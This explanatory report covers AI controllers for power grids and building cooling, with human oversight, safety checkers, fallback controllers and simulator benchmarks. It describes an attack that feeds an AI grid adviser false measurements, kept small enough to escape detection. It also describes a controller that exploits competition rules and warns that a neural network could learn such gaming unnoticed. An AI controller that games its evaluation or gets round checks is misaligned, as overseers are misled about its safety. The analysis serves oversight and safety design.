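
### AI4REALNET's three modes of control

AI4REALNET is an EU-funded research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include TenneT and the French grid company RTE. Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out the project's framework, which has three modes of cooperation between people and AI. The last column of the table relates these modes to the usual terms for human oversight.

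| Mode | Who acts | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted full human control | Only the operator | In the loop |
| Joint decision-making | The operator or the AI, each aware of what the other is doing | In the loop for some actions, on the loop for others |
| Full AI-based control | The AI, through simple automatic functions that the operator combines | On the loop, with the ability to take back detailed control |

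GridOptions offers only the first mode. The researchers want it to prove reliable, robust and explainable before TenneT tries a more advanced mode. They also note that a full risk assessment in view of the AI Act was still to come. Other grid companies already use more automation for some tasks. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid, uses an AI tool that decides how much balancing power the grid needs and activates it automatically, while operators keep an overview.

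Letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's would be a useful step towards joint decision-making. Koster's proposed interface goes further, and would let an operator fix the settings of one substation and ask for a new search of the others, or test whether a plan would work under two different weather forecasts. This would help with uncertain forecasts and with plans missing from the list. It would also keep operators in practice, because they would still have to come up with ideas.

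The project also compared decision-making in its three sectors by working through scenarios with industry representatives. It found many similarities, such as conflicting objectives and time pressure, but railways and air traffic were the most alike. Results from those two sectors may therefore not carry over fully to grids.

An assistant built on a language model could let operators make such requests in ordinary sentences. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US energy department is funding AI tools that support grid operators in real time. But a fluent explanation isn't evidence that a plan is safe, so operators would have to run a language model's proposals through the same simulation as any other plan.

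### Testing an AI adviser with false measurements

AI4REALNET researchers have also worked on what happens when an AI system receives wrong data. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an adviser trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated grid. They changed the measurements that reached the adviser but left the grid itself unchanged, and they did this in three ways:

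- Random faults imitate broken equipment. A measurement drops to zero or becomes inaccurate, on average for half an hour.
- A calculated attack makes small changes to many measurements at every step, so that the adviser's best action looks less attractive to it.
- A second AI system learns when and how to interfere in order to do the most damage.

The researchers measure robustness partly by how often the adviser changes its recommendation and how different the new one is. Switching to an equally good action is less of a concern than letting the grid fail, so they also record how well the grid performs and how long it keeps running. They measure resilience by how much performance drops and how long it takes to recover. They also identify the inputs that most often change the recommendation when someone tampers with them, which could help a grid company decide which meters to protect or duplicate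 first.

These tests cover only the adviser, not the operator who receives its advice. An operator could in principle catch a bad recommendation by simulating it, but only with correct data. The calculated attack changes each value by no more than 10%. The researchers chose that limit because earlier work had found that the software grid companies use to reconcile their measurements cannot detect changes of that size. If the false values enter before that software, the operator's simulation will use them too. The operator would then need to check the values against a separate source, such as a phone call to the power plant or a meter on another network.

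## Learned controllers that reconfigure a simulated grid

GridOptions leaves every switching decision to an operator, who has an evening to compare plans. A controller trained by reinforcement learning could choose topology actions and carry them out itself, every five minutes if necessary. Researchers have been building such controllers since 2019, but they test them on simulated grids, where a blackout does no harm. The tests measure how much performance a company gives up by using a controller that people can read, and how often a controller can warn an operator before it fails, both of which matter for human oversight.

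### The number of possible topologies

In a substation with two busbars, each line, generator or load can connect to either one, so n elements allow 2^n assignments. Swapping the two busbars makes no electrical difference, so only 2^(n−1) of these are distinct. A substation with six elements has 32 distinct arrangements, and ten such substations have 32^10, or about 10^15, combinations. A computer that checked a million combinations per second would need about 36 years to check them all.

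*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) shows how to exclude useless arrangements and count the rest. Suppose the six elements are four lines, a generator and a load. In three of the 32 arrangements, the generator, the load or both are on a busbar with no line. In another 16, one busbar has only one line, so losing that line would isolate the busbar. That leaves 13 arrangements per substation and about 140 billion combinations for ten such substations. On a standard test grid with 14 substations, the same filter reduces 390 billion topologies to about 330,000. The filter checks only that everything stays connected, so many of the remaining topologies may still overload a line.

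Large substations account for most of the possible topology actions. A substation with 17 elements has 65,536 arrangements. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated grid of 36 substations with 66,918 possible topology actions, more than 97.9% of them at a single substation.

Operators also have to plan sequences of actions, because an action that relieves a line now may rule out a better one later. If 203 actions are available at each step, there are about 1.7 billion possible sequences of four. Operators therefore rely on experience and manuals, and in practice return to a few familiar topologies.

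If a better search found topology actions that avoided 1% of Germany's €2.9 billion annual congestion management costs, which include redispatch, it would save €29 million a year.

### The competitions and their simulator

In 2019 the French grid company RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Competitors submit a program that must keep a simulated grid running for a week, a month or longer. From 2020 the competitions used Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that RTE developed. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) trace the history of the competitions in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*.

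Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the controller receives the state of the grid and chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the new power flows. By default, the controller may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step, and then has to wait before changing the same equipment again. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects. If any consumer or generator loses its connection, the scenario ends as a blackout.

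| Competition | Substations | What was new | Winning approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Control by topology actions alone | Two winners, both using reinforcement learning |
| Early 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance | A network that learned which topology to aim for |
| Late 2020 | 36 and 118 | Surprise line failures; more renewable power | A network that proposed actions, with simulation to choose among them |
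| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator | Learned predictions combined with simulation and rules |
| 2022, repeated in 2023 | 118 | An energy mix with little fossil fuel | 2022: tree search; 2023: a learned controller with an optimiser for redispatch |

Entries that relied on learning alone rarely won. According to van der Sar and colleagues, one of the two winners in 2019 was the only entry that did not use the simulator to check its actions. Later entries relied heavily on simple rules, such as doing nothing while all lines were below a certain loading, reconnecting lines when possible, and returning to the original topology when the grid was calm. The second- and third-place programs in 2022 used no learning. One simulated every action on a list of 314, and the other tried 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions together with redispatch.

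### Larger grids in RL2Grid

Competitors chose their own inputs and shortlists of actions, so it was hard to tell which learning method worked best. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common benchmark, created with RTE and other grid companies. The benchmark has 39 standard tasks on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. A controller that keeps the grid running for a whole month gets a survival rate of 1.

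The table shows results for topology control at the easiest level, where a controller has only 50 possible actions on the smallest grid. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts the controller's behaviour in small steps. Under the added rule, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit.

| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with the rule | Best of all methods tested |
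|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, with surprise failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with surprise failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

A survival rate of 0.29 means the grid collapsed after about nine days on average. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours and tested standard methods, so specialised controllers may do much better. But a result on 14 substations is a poor guide to how the same method will perform on 118.

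They also tried to make a controller safer by penalising overloads during training. On the smallest grid, these controllers overloaded lines more than the others did, perhaps because the extra requirement made it harder to learn to run the grid at all. A company could instead place a filter between the controller and the equipment to block unsafe actions, as engineers do with AI-run cooling in data centres.

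### How the 2026 controller chooses an action

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a search through possible continuations. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) adapts this approach to the grid of 14 substations.

The controller's state, or view of the grid, contains only the loading of each line. Zetto and colleagues also tried adding topology, generation, demand and voltage, but this made learning slower and less stable without improving the final result.

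While every line is below 98% of its limit, simple rules run the grid. They reconnect lines that have tripped and restore the original topology once the highest loading drops below 75%. When any line exceeds 98%, the controller searches for an action. Removing electrical duplicates reduces the 405 possible actions to 203.

The search builds a tree of possible futures. Its root is the present state, each branch is an action, and the simulator calculates where the action leads. Up to 250 times per decision, the program follows the tree from the root to an unexplored point and adds a new state there. At each fork it takes the action with the highest value of

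Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this action)

Q is the average reward that the action has produced in the search so far, P is the probability that the neural network assigns to it, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has passed this fork 100 times. Action A has an average reward of 0.9, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits, so its value is 0.9 + 0.5 × 10 ÷ 61, or about 0.98. Action B has an average reward of 0.7, a probability of 0.3 and only 4 visits, so its value is 0.7 + 0.3 × 10 ÷ 5, or 1.3. B's few visits give it the higher value, so the program tries it next.

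The search ends early if it finds enough branches that lead to a long calm period. The program then picks the action whose branch kept the grid running longest and stores it with the line loadings. The network trains on these pairs and gradually learns to suggest the actions the search would have found.

The reward tells the search what counts as success. In the original version, which an Austrian-led team used to win the 2022 competition, the reward falls as lines become more heavily loaded or go out of service:

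reward = e^(−u − 0.5 × number of lines out of service)

If the highest loading is at most 100%, u is the amount by which it exceeds 50%. At 90% with every line in service, u is 0.4 and the reward is 0.67. If one line is out, the reward drops to 0.41. Zetto and colleagues compared this reward with a much simpler one, which is 1 for every step in which the grid keeps running and 0 if the grid fails or the action is illegal.

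### What the 2026 controller achieved

Each test lasted up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, redispatch only | 1,670 | 20.7% |
| PPO, topology actions | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| PPO that first imitates a rule-based controller | 4,130 | 51.2% |
| Best PPO version, with added rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| Tree search, original reward | 7,486 | 92.8% |
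| Tree search, simple reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

The simple reward accounted for most of the gap between the best PPO version and the best tree search. Zetto and colleagues suggest that a detailed reward penalises high loadings that do no lasting harm, so the search may abandon the one branch that would have saved the grid. But the simple reward gives the controller no reason to prefer a line at 70% of its limit to one at 99%, as long as the grid survives. An operator would care about that difference, because it determines whether the grid can withstand the next failure.

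Every shortfall in survival time is a blackout, so a controller that survives 98.4% of the time would black out the grid in about 3% of months if failures came halfway through the month on average. The figures are also somewhat inflated because they average each training run's best performance. The tree search needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the best PPO version.

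The neural network contributed little. A version that searched without guidance from the network survived 7,220 steps, compared with 7,250 with guidance, and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues conclude that the intelligence in grid control may come more from the search and knowledge of physics than from what the network has learned. This is encouraging for oversight because engineers can inspect a search to see which actions the program tried and what line loadings it predicted for each.

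### Rules against learning

Lehna and colleagues made an early systematic comparison of rule-based and learned controllers in 2023. Their rule-based controller waited until a line reached 90% of its limit, then simulated each action on a shortlist of 508. It preferred actions that would keep the grid stable even if another line failed, and it returned to the original topology when the grid was calm. The learned controller used the same shortlist and some of the same rules, but a neural network decided which actions to try first.

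The rule-based and learned controllers both ran on 24 scenarios from the 2020 competition with 30 different sets of random events. The competition's scale gives 0 for doing nothing and 80 for completing every scenario. The rule-based controller averaged 48.90 and the learned one 49.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two improvements to the rules had raised the rule-based score from 38.44, so choosing better actions mattered far more than learning did. The learned controller was faster because it usually found a suitable action without simulating the whole list.

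Later work found that learning had an advantage in harder conditions. De Mol and colleagues, some of whom work at TenneT, used regional controllers that each proposed an action for one substation, and a coordinator that chose among the proposals. On a grid of five substations, an entirely rule-based version completed every test. The table gives the average number of steps survived on a grid of 14 substations, again out of 8,064.

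| Controller | No surprise failures | Surprise line failures |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,528 | 350 |
| Rules: simulate every action and take the best | 7,717 | 622 |
| One learned controller | 6,744 | 517 |
| Rule-based proposals, learned coordinator | 7,854 | 924 |
| Learned proposals, learned coordinator | 7,511 | 1,122 |

The rule-based controller looks only one step ahead, which was almost enough in tests without surprise line failures. When lines failed without warning, the best learned system lasted nearly twice as long, but it still kept the grid running for only about four days out of 28, and results varied widely between scenarios. Zetto and colleagues describe no surprise failures in their tests, so their 98.4% should be compared with the results from the easier tests.

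A result from November 2026 again favours explicit methods, this time on a much larger grid of 118 substations. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe a controller with no learned decision rule, which they entered in a new competition organised with AI4REALNET. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios and ranked among the top five entries.

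When a line is heavily loaded, this controller lists possible topology actions, redispatch and battery use. It estimates the effect of opening a line with a standard factor:

new flow = old flow + factor × flow on the opened line

If one line carries 300 MW, the line to be opened carries 400 MW and the factor is 0.6, the opening would raise the flow on the first line to 540 MW. The controller discards the poor candidates and simulates the rest ten minutes ahead. It then chooses the action with the lowest combined penalty for overloads, wasted renewable power and redispatch.

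Part of its design exploits the rules of the competition. The program that causes surprise failures can strike a region only if all the lines it targets there are in service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore keep one of these lines disconnected in each region when the grid can spare it, which prevents some of the failures. On a real grid, lightning can strike whether or not a line is disconnected, and the missing line would leave less spare capacity.

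They describe this trick openly, and anyone who reads the controller's rules can find it. A neural network could learn the same trick by trial and error, and its developers might notice only that its score had improved. This is a strong practical argument for explicit rules, which make it easier for an overseer to discover that a controller performs well for the wrong reason.

### The price of a controller people can read

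Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that companies and public bodies should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model can do the job. She says this need not reduce accuracy, contrary to common belief. When the data consist of meaningful variables, many models often predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Rudin also objects to explaining a black box afterwards, because any explanation short of the full model matches it imperfectly and may mislead.

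Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, tested something close to this on the grid of 14 substations. They trained a neural controller with PPO and recorded what it did whenever a line exceeded 85% of its limit. They used these examples to train a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and limited it to 100 end points. For comparison, they trained a random forest, which combines 100 larger trees and is far too big to read.

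| Controller | Three-week tests completed, out of 100 | Average steps survived, out of 6,048 |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 3 | 1,584 |
| Neural network | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 59 | 4,728 |
| Random forest | 59 | 4,728 |

The readable tree outperformed the neural network it was copied from, so readability did not reduce performance in this experiment. But the network was a weak baseline, because it had trained for only 200,000 steps and still chose partly at random among actions it rated similarly. The tree always takes the same action in the same situation, which removed some of those poor choices. It survived 78% of the available time, whereas the tree search of Zetto and colleagues survived 98% on the same type of grid. The two studies used different test lengths and training methods, so the gap of 20 percentage points only roughly indicates how much performance a readable controller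 might lose.

It is also easier to read the tree's rules than to judge whether they are sound. The tree first checks which busbar a particular element is connected to, and one result leads straight to a single action that covers 89.6% of the examples. An engineer can follow this without knowing why the action helps. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules based mainly on topology may fail when the same topology occurs with different power flows. In one test, the tree briefly loaded a line above 120% of its limit. They recommend independent safety checks and a conservative fallback, even though people can read every rule.

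One objection to extending Rudin's argument to large control problems is the number of possible actions. A decision tree with 100 end points can select at most 100 different actions, while a single large substation may have 65,000 arrangements. A bigger tree could cover more of them, but it would eventually become too large for anyone to read.

Errors also accumulate in sequential control. A wrong re-arrest prediction affects one case, but one wrong switching action can end the whole run. A controller that handles 99.9% of critical situations correctly has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 of them. At 99%, the chance falls to 37%. A loss of accuracy that would hardly matter in a courtroom study could therefore determine whether a controller keeps a grid running. The results of de Mol and colleagues fit this pattern, since simple rules were good enough on a grid with five substations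 but fell behind on one with 14 once lines began to fail.

The question remains open for large grids, because none of these studies compares a readable tree with a well-trained neural network on 118 substations, where the standard black-box methods in RL2Grid also performed badly. Krame Kadurha and colleagues did much better with a method whose criteria are all written down, although nobody could follow all its calculations in the five minutes between decisions. Explicit search may be a better compromise than a small tree, because engineers can study the criteria beforehand and an operator can check the predicted flows of the chosen action. The experiments on human overseers also suggest that such checks help more than an account of the machine's reasoning.

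Operators could also choose between controllers with known priorities. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of trained controllers that give different weights to low line loading, few switching actions and staying close to the original topology. An operator could pick one for a stormy week and another for a calm one without understanding how either works internally. So far the controllers have been tested only on a simulated grid with five substations.

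### Warning the operator before failing

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of the 2021 competition, which required controllers to detect their own limits. The controller ran the grid by itself but could send an alarm naming which of three regions it predicted would have trouble. In principle, operators would not have to watch constantly, because they would know from the alarms when to take over.

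A controller that sent alarms all day would be useless, so the organisers gave each one a budget of human attention. Each alarm used 1 point. The budget recovered at 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3, so a controller that had used all its points had to wait 16 hours before it could send another alarm.

The organisers judged 35 minutes to be the ideal warning time. An alarm less than 10 minutes before a blackout left the operator too little time to study the problem, and one more than an hour before was too vague. For a valid alarm, the score was

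alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| ÷ 25) × r

Here m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, and r is 1 if the alarm was for the right region and 0.67 if it wasn't. An alarm 45 minutes before the blackout therefore earned 60 points with the right region and about 40 with the wrong one. A scenario without a blackout earned 100 points, and a blackout without a valid alarm lost 200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid determined the other 70%.

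| Result | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed, out of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than 1 point of attention left | 1.5% | 10% |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

The winner used a neural network to predict the effects of up to four successive actions, simulated the most promising sequences, and sent an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. The runner-up relied mostly on rules and reacted more readily to any overload, which used up its budget.

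In three of eight blackouts, the winning controller raised its last alarm only about 10 minutes before the collapse, too late to be useful to an operator relying on it. Marot and colleagues found that such failures often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line, which no controller can predict. A controller can, however, calculate whether it could keep the grid running if a particular line failed, and warn the operator if it could not.

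They tested this idea with simple alarm rules on 24 other scenarios, none of which the controllers completed. Adding a simulation of possible line failures raised the number of valid alarms from 14 to 21 with a controller that did nothing, but only from 10 to 13 with a more capable one. The capable controller solved the obvious problems, so many early alarms were unnecessary and used up the alarm budget. The remaining failures also had more complicated causes. Better controllers may therefore fail less often but in ways that are harder to warn of in advance.

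False alarms are a problem too. The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the test, but only five blackouts followed a valid alarm. Some of the other alarms may have warned of real dangers that the controller then averted. An operator would still have learned that most alarms were not followed by a blackout, and might have responded more slowly to the next one.

No human operator took part in the competition. The attention budget is based on the assumptions that every alarm takes the same effort to handle, even at three in the morning or during a storm, and that an operator who is warned in time can act on the warning effectively. FirstEnergy's operators did not manage that in 2003, even after they had recognised the danger. An operator out of practice might need more than 35 minutes to find a remedy that the controller had missed.

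### From the simulator to a live grid

Marchesini and colleagues list several ways in which their benchmark is simpler than real operation, and van der Sar and colleagues add others.

| In the simulator | On a live grid |
|---|---|
| At most 118 substations | Hundreds to thousands of connection points |
| Synthetic data on demand and generation | Real data, with unusual events |
| Complete measurements at every step | Some measurements are missing or wrong |
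| A few lines fail at random | The grid has to withstand the loss of any single element |
| Overloaded lines disconnect after a few steps | Operators try to prevent overheating in the first place |
| Any element can connect to either busbar | Equipment rules out some connections |
| The simulator takes care of voltage | Voltage can cause a blackout, as in Spain and Portugal |

The treatment of failures may matter most. A controller can complete a simulated month while breaching the N-1 criterion if the critical line happens to keep working. Testing every possible failure at every step would expose the breach but make training much slower.

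Omitting voltage is equally serious for a controller that has learned only to reduce line loading. Marchesini and colleagues also note that engineers disagree about how often breakers can switch without wearing out, so a controller that reconfigures the grid many times a week might damage equipment in ways the simulator does not record.

Marot and colleagues wrote in 2021 that purely autonomous controllers would not be in use any time soon. Five years later, the research literature seems to contain no report of a learned controller switching lines or busbars on a real transmission grid without human approval, although a grid company could have run an unpublished trial. Swissgrid's AI tool activates balancing power automatically, but it does not reconfigure the grid. In August 2026, Zetto and colleagues still described adoption by grid operators as in the future, and said the main obstacles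 were handling large grids and making decisions that people can interpret.

A company could reduce some of the uncertainty by running a learned controller alongside its operators for a year without connecting it to any breaker. Engineers could feed it live measurements, simulate each action it proposed with each grid component failing in turn, and compare the results with what the operators did. This would test the controller on real data at no risk to consumers, but it would leave the operators' ability to take over untested, because they would have been running the grid by hand throughout.

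## Data-centre cooling run by AI within fixed limits

Learned controllers have so far reconfigured only simulated grids, but in 2018 Google let one run the cooling equipment in several of its data centres. Google restricted what the controller could do, checked each command before the equipment carried it out, and kept conventional rules ready to take over, but did not make the controller's reasoning readable.

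### From advice to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a human-in-the-loop system, which recommended cooling settings that data-centre operators reviewed and carried out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But the operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether they could get similar energy savings without the manual work.

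The 2018 system changes the cooling settings itself. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It then sends the data centre the combination predicted to use the least energy within the safety limits. If operators had to approve every decision, they would have to review 288 a day.

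Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discards actions whose effects it cannot predict confidently. It checks the rest against limits the operators define, and the data centre's own control system then checks them against a separate set. The AI runs in the cloud and stays in constant contact with the equipment. If continuous monitoring shows that the AI has broken a limit, the cooling returns smoothly and automatically to a neutral state, and conventional rules can take over. Operators can switch out of AI control at any time, and their orders override the AI's.

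When direct control began, the data centres used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before, and nine months later they used about 30% less. These figures compare the data centres with their own past, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of the gain. Gamble and Gao do not say how much of it came from removing the human approval step. Google chose to keep the system within a narrow operating range, although this reduced the savings.

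### Trials in two commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google later tested a similar system with Trane, a company that supplies building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months and gave a much better comparison than the data-centre figures, because the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling.

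The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had improved its own rules before the trials, so the savings over an ordinary building might be larger. The AI saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines were close to full capacity and it had few options.

Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that obeyed 59 limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 other quantities that also had limits. The controller kept a combination only if

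average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

Suppose water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). If the networks predict 44.5°F on average with a spread of 0.7°F, the sum is 45.2°F, so the controller rejects the combination. The more the networks' predictions differ, the further their average has to stay from the limit. The controller usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest expected energy use, but 5% of the time it tried a promising one with a less certain prediction.

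Control went back to Trane's rules automatically if no combination passed, or if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. Google or Trane could also switch the AI off by hand. After that, AI control stayed off until Trane turned it back on.

It is unclear how widely companies use such systems today. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from commercial buildings as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, citing the lack of any known public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues say their algorithm resembles the one used in those data centres. Google seems to have published no later figures on how many of its data centres AI controls, or how often operators have had to take over.

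### Limits, a checker and a fallback

The cooling systems are examples of a general design that adds three parts to an AI controller. The first is a set of operating limits written by people. The second is a checker that predicts the result of each proposed action and blocks or changes any action that would break a limit. The third is a simpler fallback controller that takes over if the checker finds no acceptable action.

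Let x be the present state of the grid, p the action that the AI proposes, and f(x, a) the state that the checker predicts after action a. The safe set S contains all the states that the engineers accept. The rule is then

applied action = the available action a closest to p for which f(x, a) is in S

A safe proposal goes through unchanged because it is already the closest safe action. "Closest" needs a definition for each kind of equipment. For a battery, the distance between two actions can be their difference in megawatts. For switching, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) counts how many controls differ from the proposal.

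Suppose a battery is at the end of a line that can carry 100 MW. The district around it is using 82 MW, electricity is cheap, and the AI proposes to charge at 30 MW. That would put 112 MW on the line, so the checker reduces the charging to 18 MW. A careful company would leave some capacity spare, because demand might rise before the next decision and the loss of a neighbouring line might push more power onto this one.

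| What the checker allows for (invented figures) | Flow before charging | Most the battery may charge |
|---|---|---|
| Present demand only | 82 MW | 18 MW |
| Also a 5 MW rise in demand | 87 MW | 13 MW |
| Also 9 MW from the loss of a neighbouring line | 96 MW | 4 MW |

A checker that looks only at the line can approve an action that makes a later overload unavoidable. Suppose that demand will exceed the line's limit by 10 MW for two hours this evening, so the battery has to supply 20 MWh. In the afternoon, the AI proposes to sell the stored energy at a good price. Discharging the battery reduces the flow on the line, so a checker that looks only five minutes ahead approves the sale. By evening the battery is empty, and the AI can no longer prevent the overload.

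The safe set therefore has to exclude states that are within limits now but make a later breach unavoidable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the set so that from every state in it, at least one action is certain to keep the system inside. For the battery, this means adding a rule that it must hold at least 20 megawatt-hours when the evening peak begins.

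The checker can also run more often than the controller. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based home energy management systems* (2024) describes a test on real equipment where the controllers chose new settings every 15 minutes. Every five seconds, a safety layer compared those settings with the latest measurements and changed them only as much as needed to stay within the grid connection's limit.

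### What people would have to understand

An overseer of this battery needs to know the line's limit, the margins, the evening reserve and how the checker calculates the flow. An engineer can write all of that on a page and test it separately from the AI. The overseer does not need to know why the AI proposed charging at 30 MW.

The checker also stays the same when the AI changes, because the limits on the settings do not depend on the AI's training. Luo and colleagues retrained their neural networks every day, so anyone who had worked out how one day's networks behaved would have been overseeing different ones the next. Because the checker works at the controller's speed, it can also stop a bad order that no person would have had time to read.

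With this approach, grid companies would not have to choose between a controller that people can understand and one that performs well. A company could use whichever controller scored best in simulation, however obscure, and put its effort into the limits and the checker. This is a strong argument, and probably the most practical answer to the demand that people understand what they oversee. But the approach works only if the limits are complete and the checker is simple and correct, and the building trials had trouble with each of these.

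### Limits that nobody wrote down

Building managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but listing every limit in advance was much harder because nobody had ever asked them to. Luo and colleagues arrived at their 59 limits on settings and 24 on results after long discussions with Trane and the managers, and had to keep revising them during the trials.

Some mistakes came to light because they made the limits too strict. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. At other times, engineers noticed that the old rules had done something sensible that the AI was not allowed to do. When a limit is missing, the controller keeps running and the checker approves its actions, so people don't discover the mistake until something goes wrong.

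Voltage is an obvious candidate for a fixed limit on a grid. A checker that tested only against each line's current limit would have approved the cuts in line flows that raised the voltage in Spain in 2025.

Written limits can be hard to understand. One temperature limit in the trials depended on six other values, combined through several nested minimums and maximums. Some of these values were measurements, and the building's managers chose the others. An engineer can calculate such a limit, but few operators could tell at a glance whether it was sensible.

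### Predictions that are wrong

The software could guarantee the limits on settings because it never proposed a setting outside them. It could not guarantee the 24 limits on results, such as how warm the water could become, because it checked them using the same neural networks that predicted energy use. This made the checker part of the controller, and people could not understand one without the other. Luo and colleagues report that the AI stayed within the limits on results most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

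An early version of the networks had a worse fault, which was that its predictions depended little on the settings. The old rules had hardly varied the settings, so the training data contained little evidence of their effect. The average error still looked good, but a checker with this fault would rate almost every setting as equally safe. The engineers found the fault by testing the networks against a few dozen relationships that cooling experts already knew, such as the energy wasted by running too many chillers at low demand.

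A grid company is better placed here because it can check actions with a physical model of power flow, which does not have to be learned from data. But the model still needs correct measurements, and its simplifications can cause errors. *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2023) examined a controller with a learned linear safety layer, which assumes that effects are proportional to their causes. The study concluded that such a layer might not be able to represent a more complicated energy system, and that its corrections during training made the controller perform worse.

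Sensor errors also make human oversight harder. In one building, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The supply limit was 45°F, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F. An operator who saw only the chiller's setting might have overridden a good decision. If the sensor on the main pipe had been the faulty one, the same adjustment would have kept the water at the wrong temperature.

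Sometimes no safe action is available. Malik tested a checker on a simulated grid of 14 substations after forced line failures. With an ordinary learned controller, the checker raised the average survival time from 50 to 158 steps out of 200, but the highest line loading still averaged 114% of the limit. According to the paper's appendix, the checker replaced each rejected action with no action, which does not relieve a line that is already overloaded. A controller that chose from a small set of prepared switching actions, with the same kind of checker, survived all 200 steps. The paper still contains drafting notes and averages only 20 runs, so these figures deserve little weight, but doing nothing is still a weak fallback for an overloaded line.

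### What the limits cost

*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) measured the drawbacks of using a checker in a simulated local grid. The grid's batteries had to hold enough charge for it to keep running if it was cut off from the main network (islanding).

| Controller | Average daily cost | Largest breach of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with the full checker | 122.69 | Practically none |
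| Trained with it, run without the islanding check | 121.39 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary learned controller | 114.34 | 0.67 |

The safe controller cost 7.3% more to run than the ordinary one. Most of the difference remained when the researchers removed the islanding check after training, so the controller had evidently learned to operate more cautiously. The checker's last-minute corrections added only about 1%. The ordinary controller was cheaper partly because it broke the rules, which saved money but left it exposed to risk.

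Oh and colleagues prove that a checker need not reduce long-run performance below that of the best controller that obeys the same limits. The proof assumes a perfect checker, which blocks an action only if it would take the system outside the largest possible safe set. In their experiments on standard simulated control tasks, controllers trained with a checker performed at least as well as those without one and never breached the limits.

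Nobody has a perfect checker for a national grid, and engineers add a margin when they are unsure about a forecast or a measurement. These margins add up quickly. In the battery example, the line had room for 18 MW of charging, but two reasonable precautions reduced what the battery could use to 4 MW. A company that wants some of that capacity back has to improve its forecasts or accept more risk, but the choice is visible and people can make it deliberately.

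### Noticing that conditions have changed

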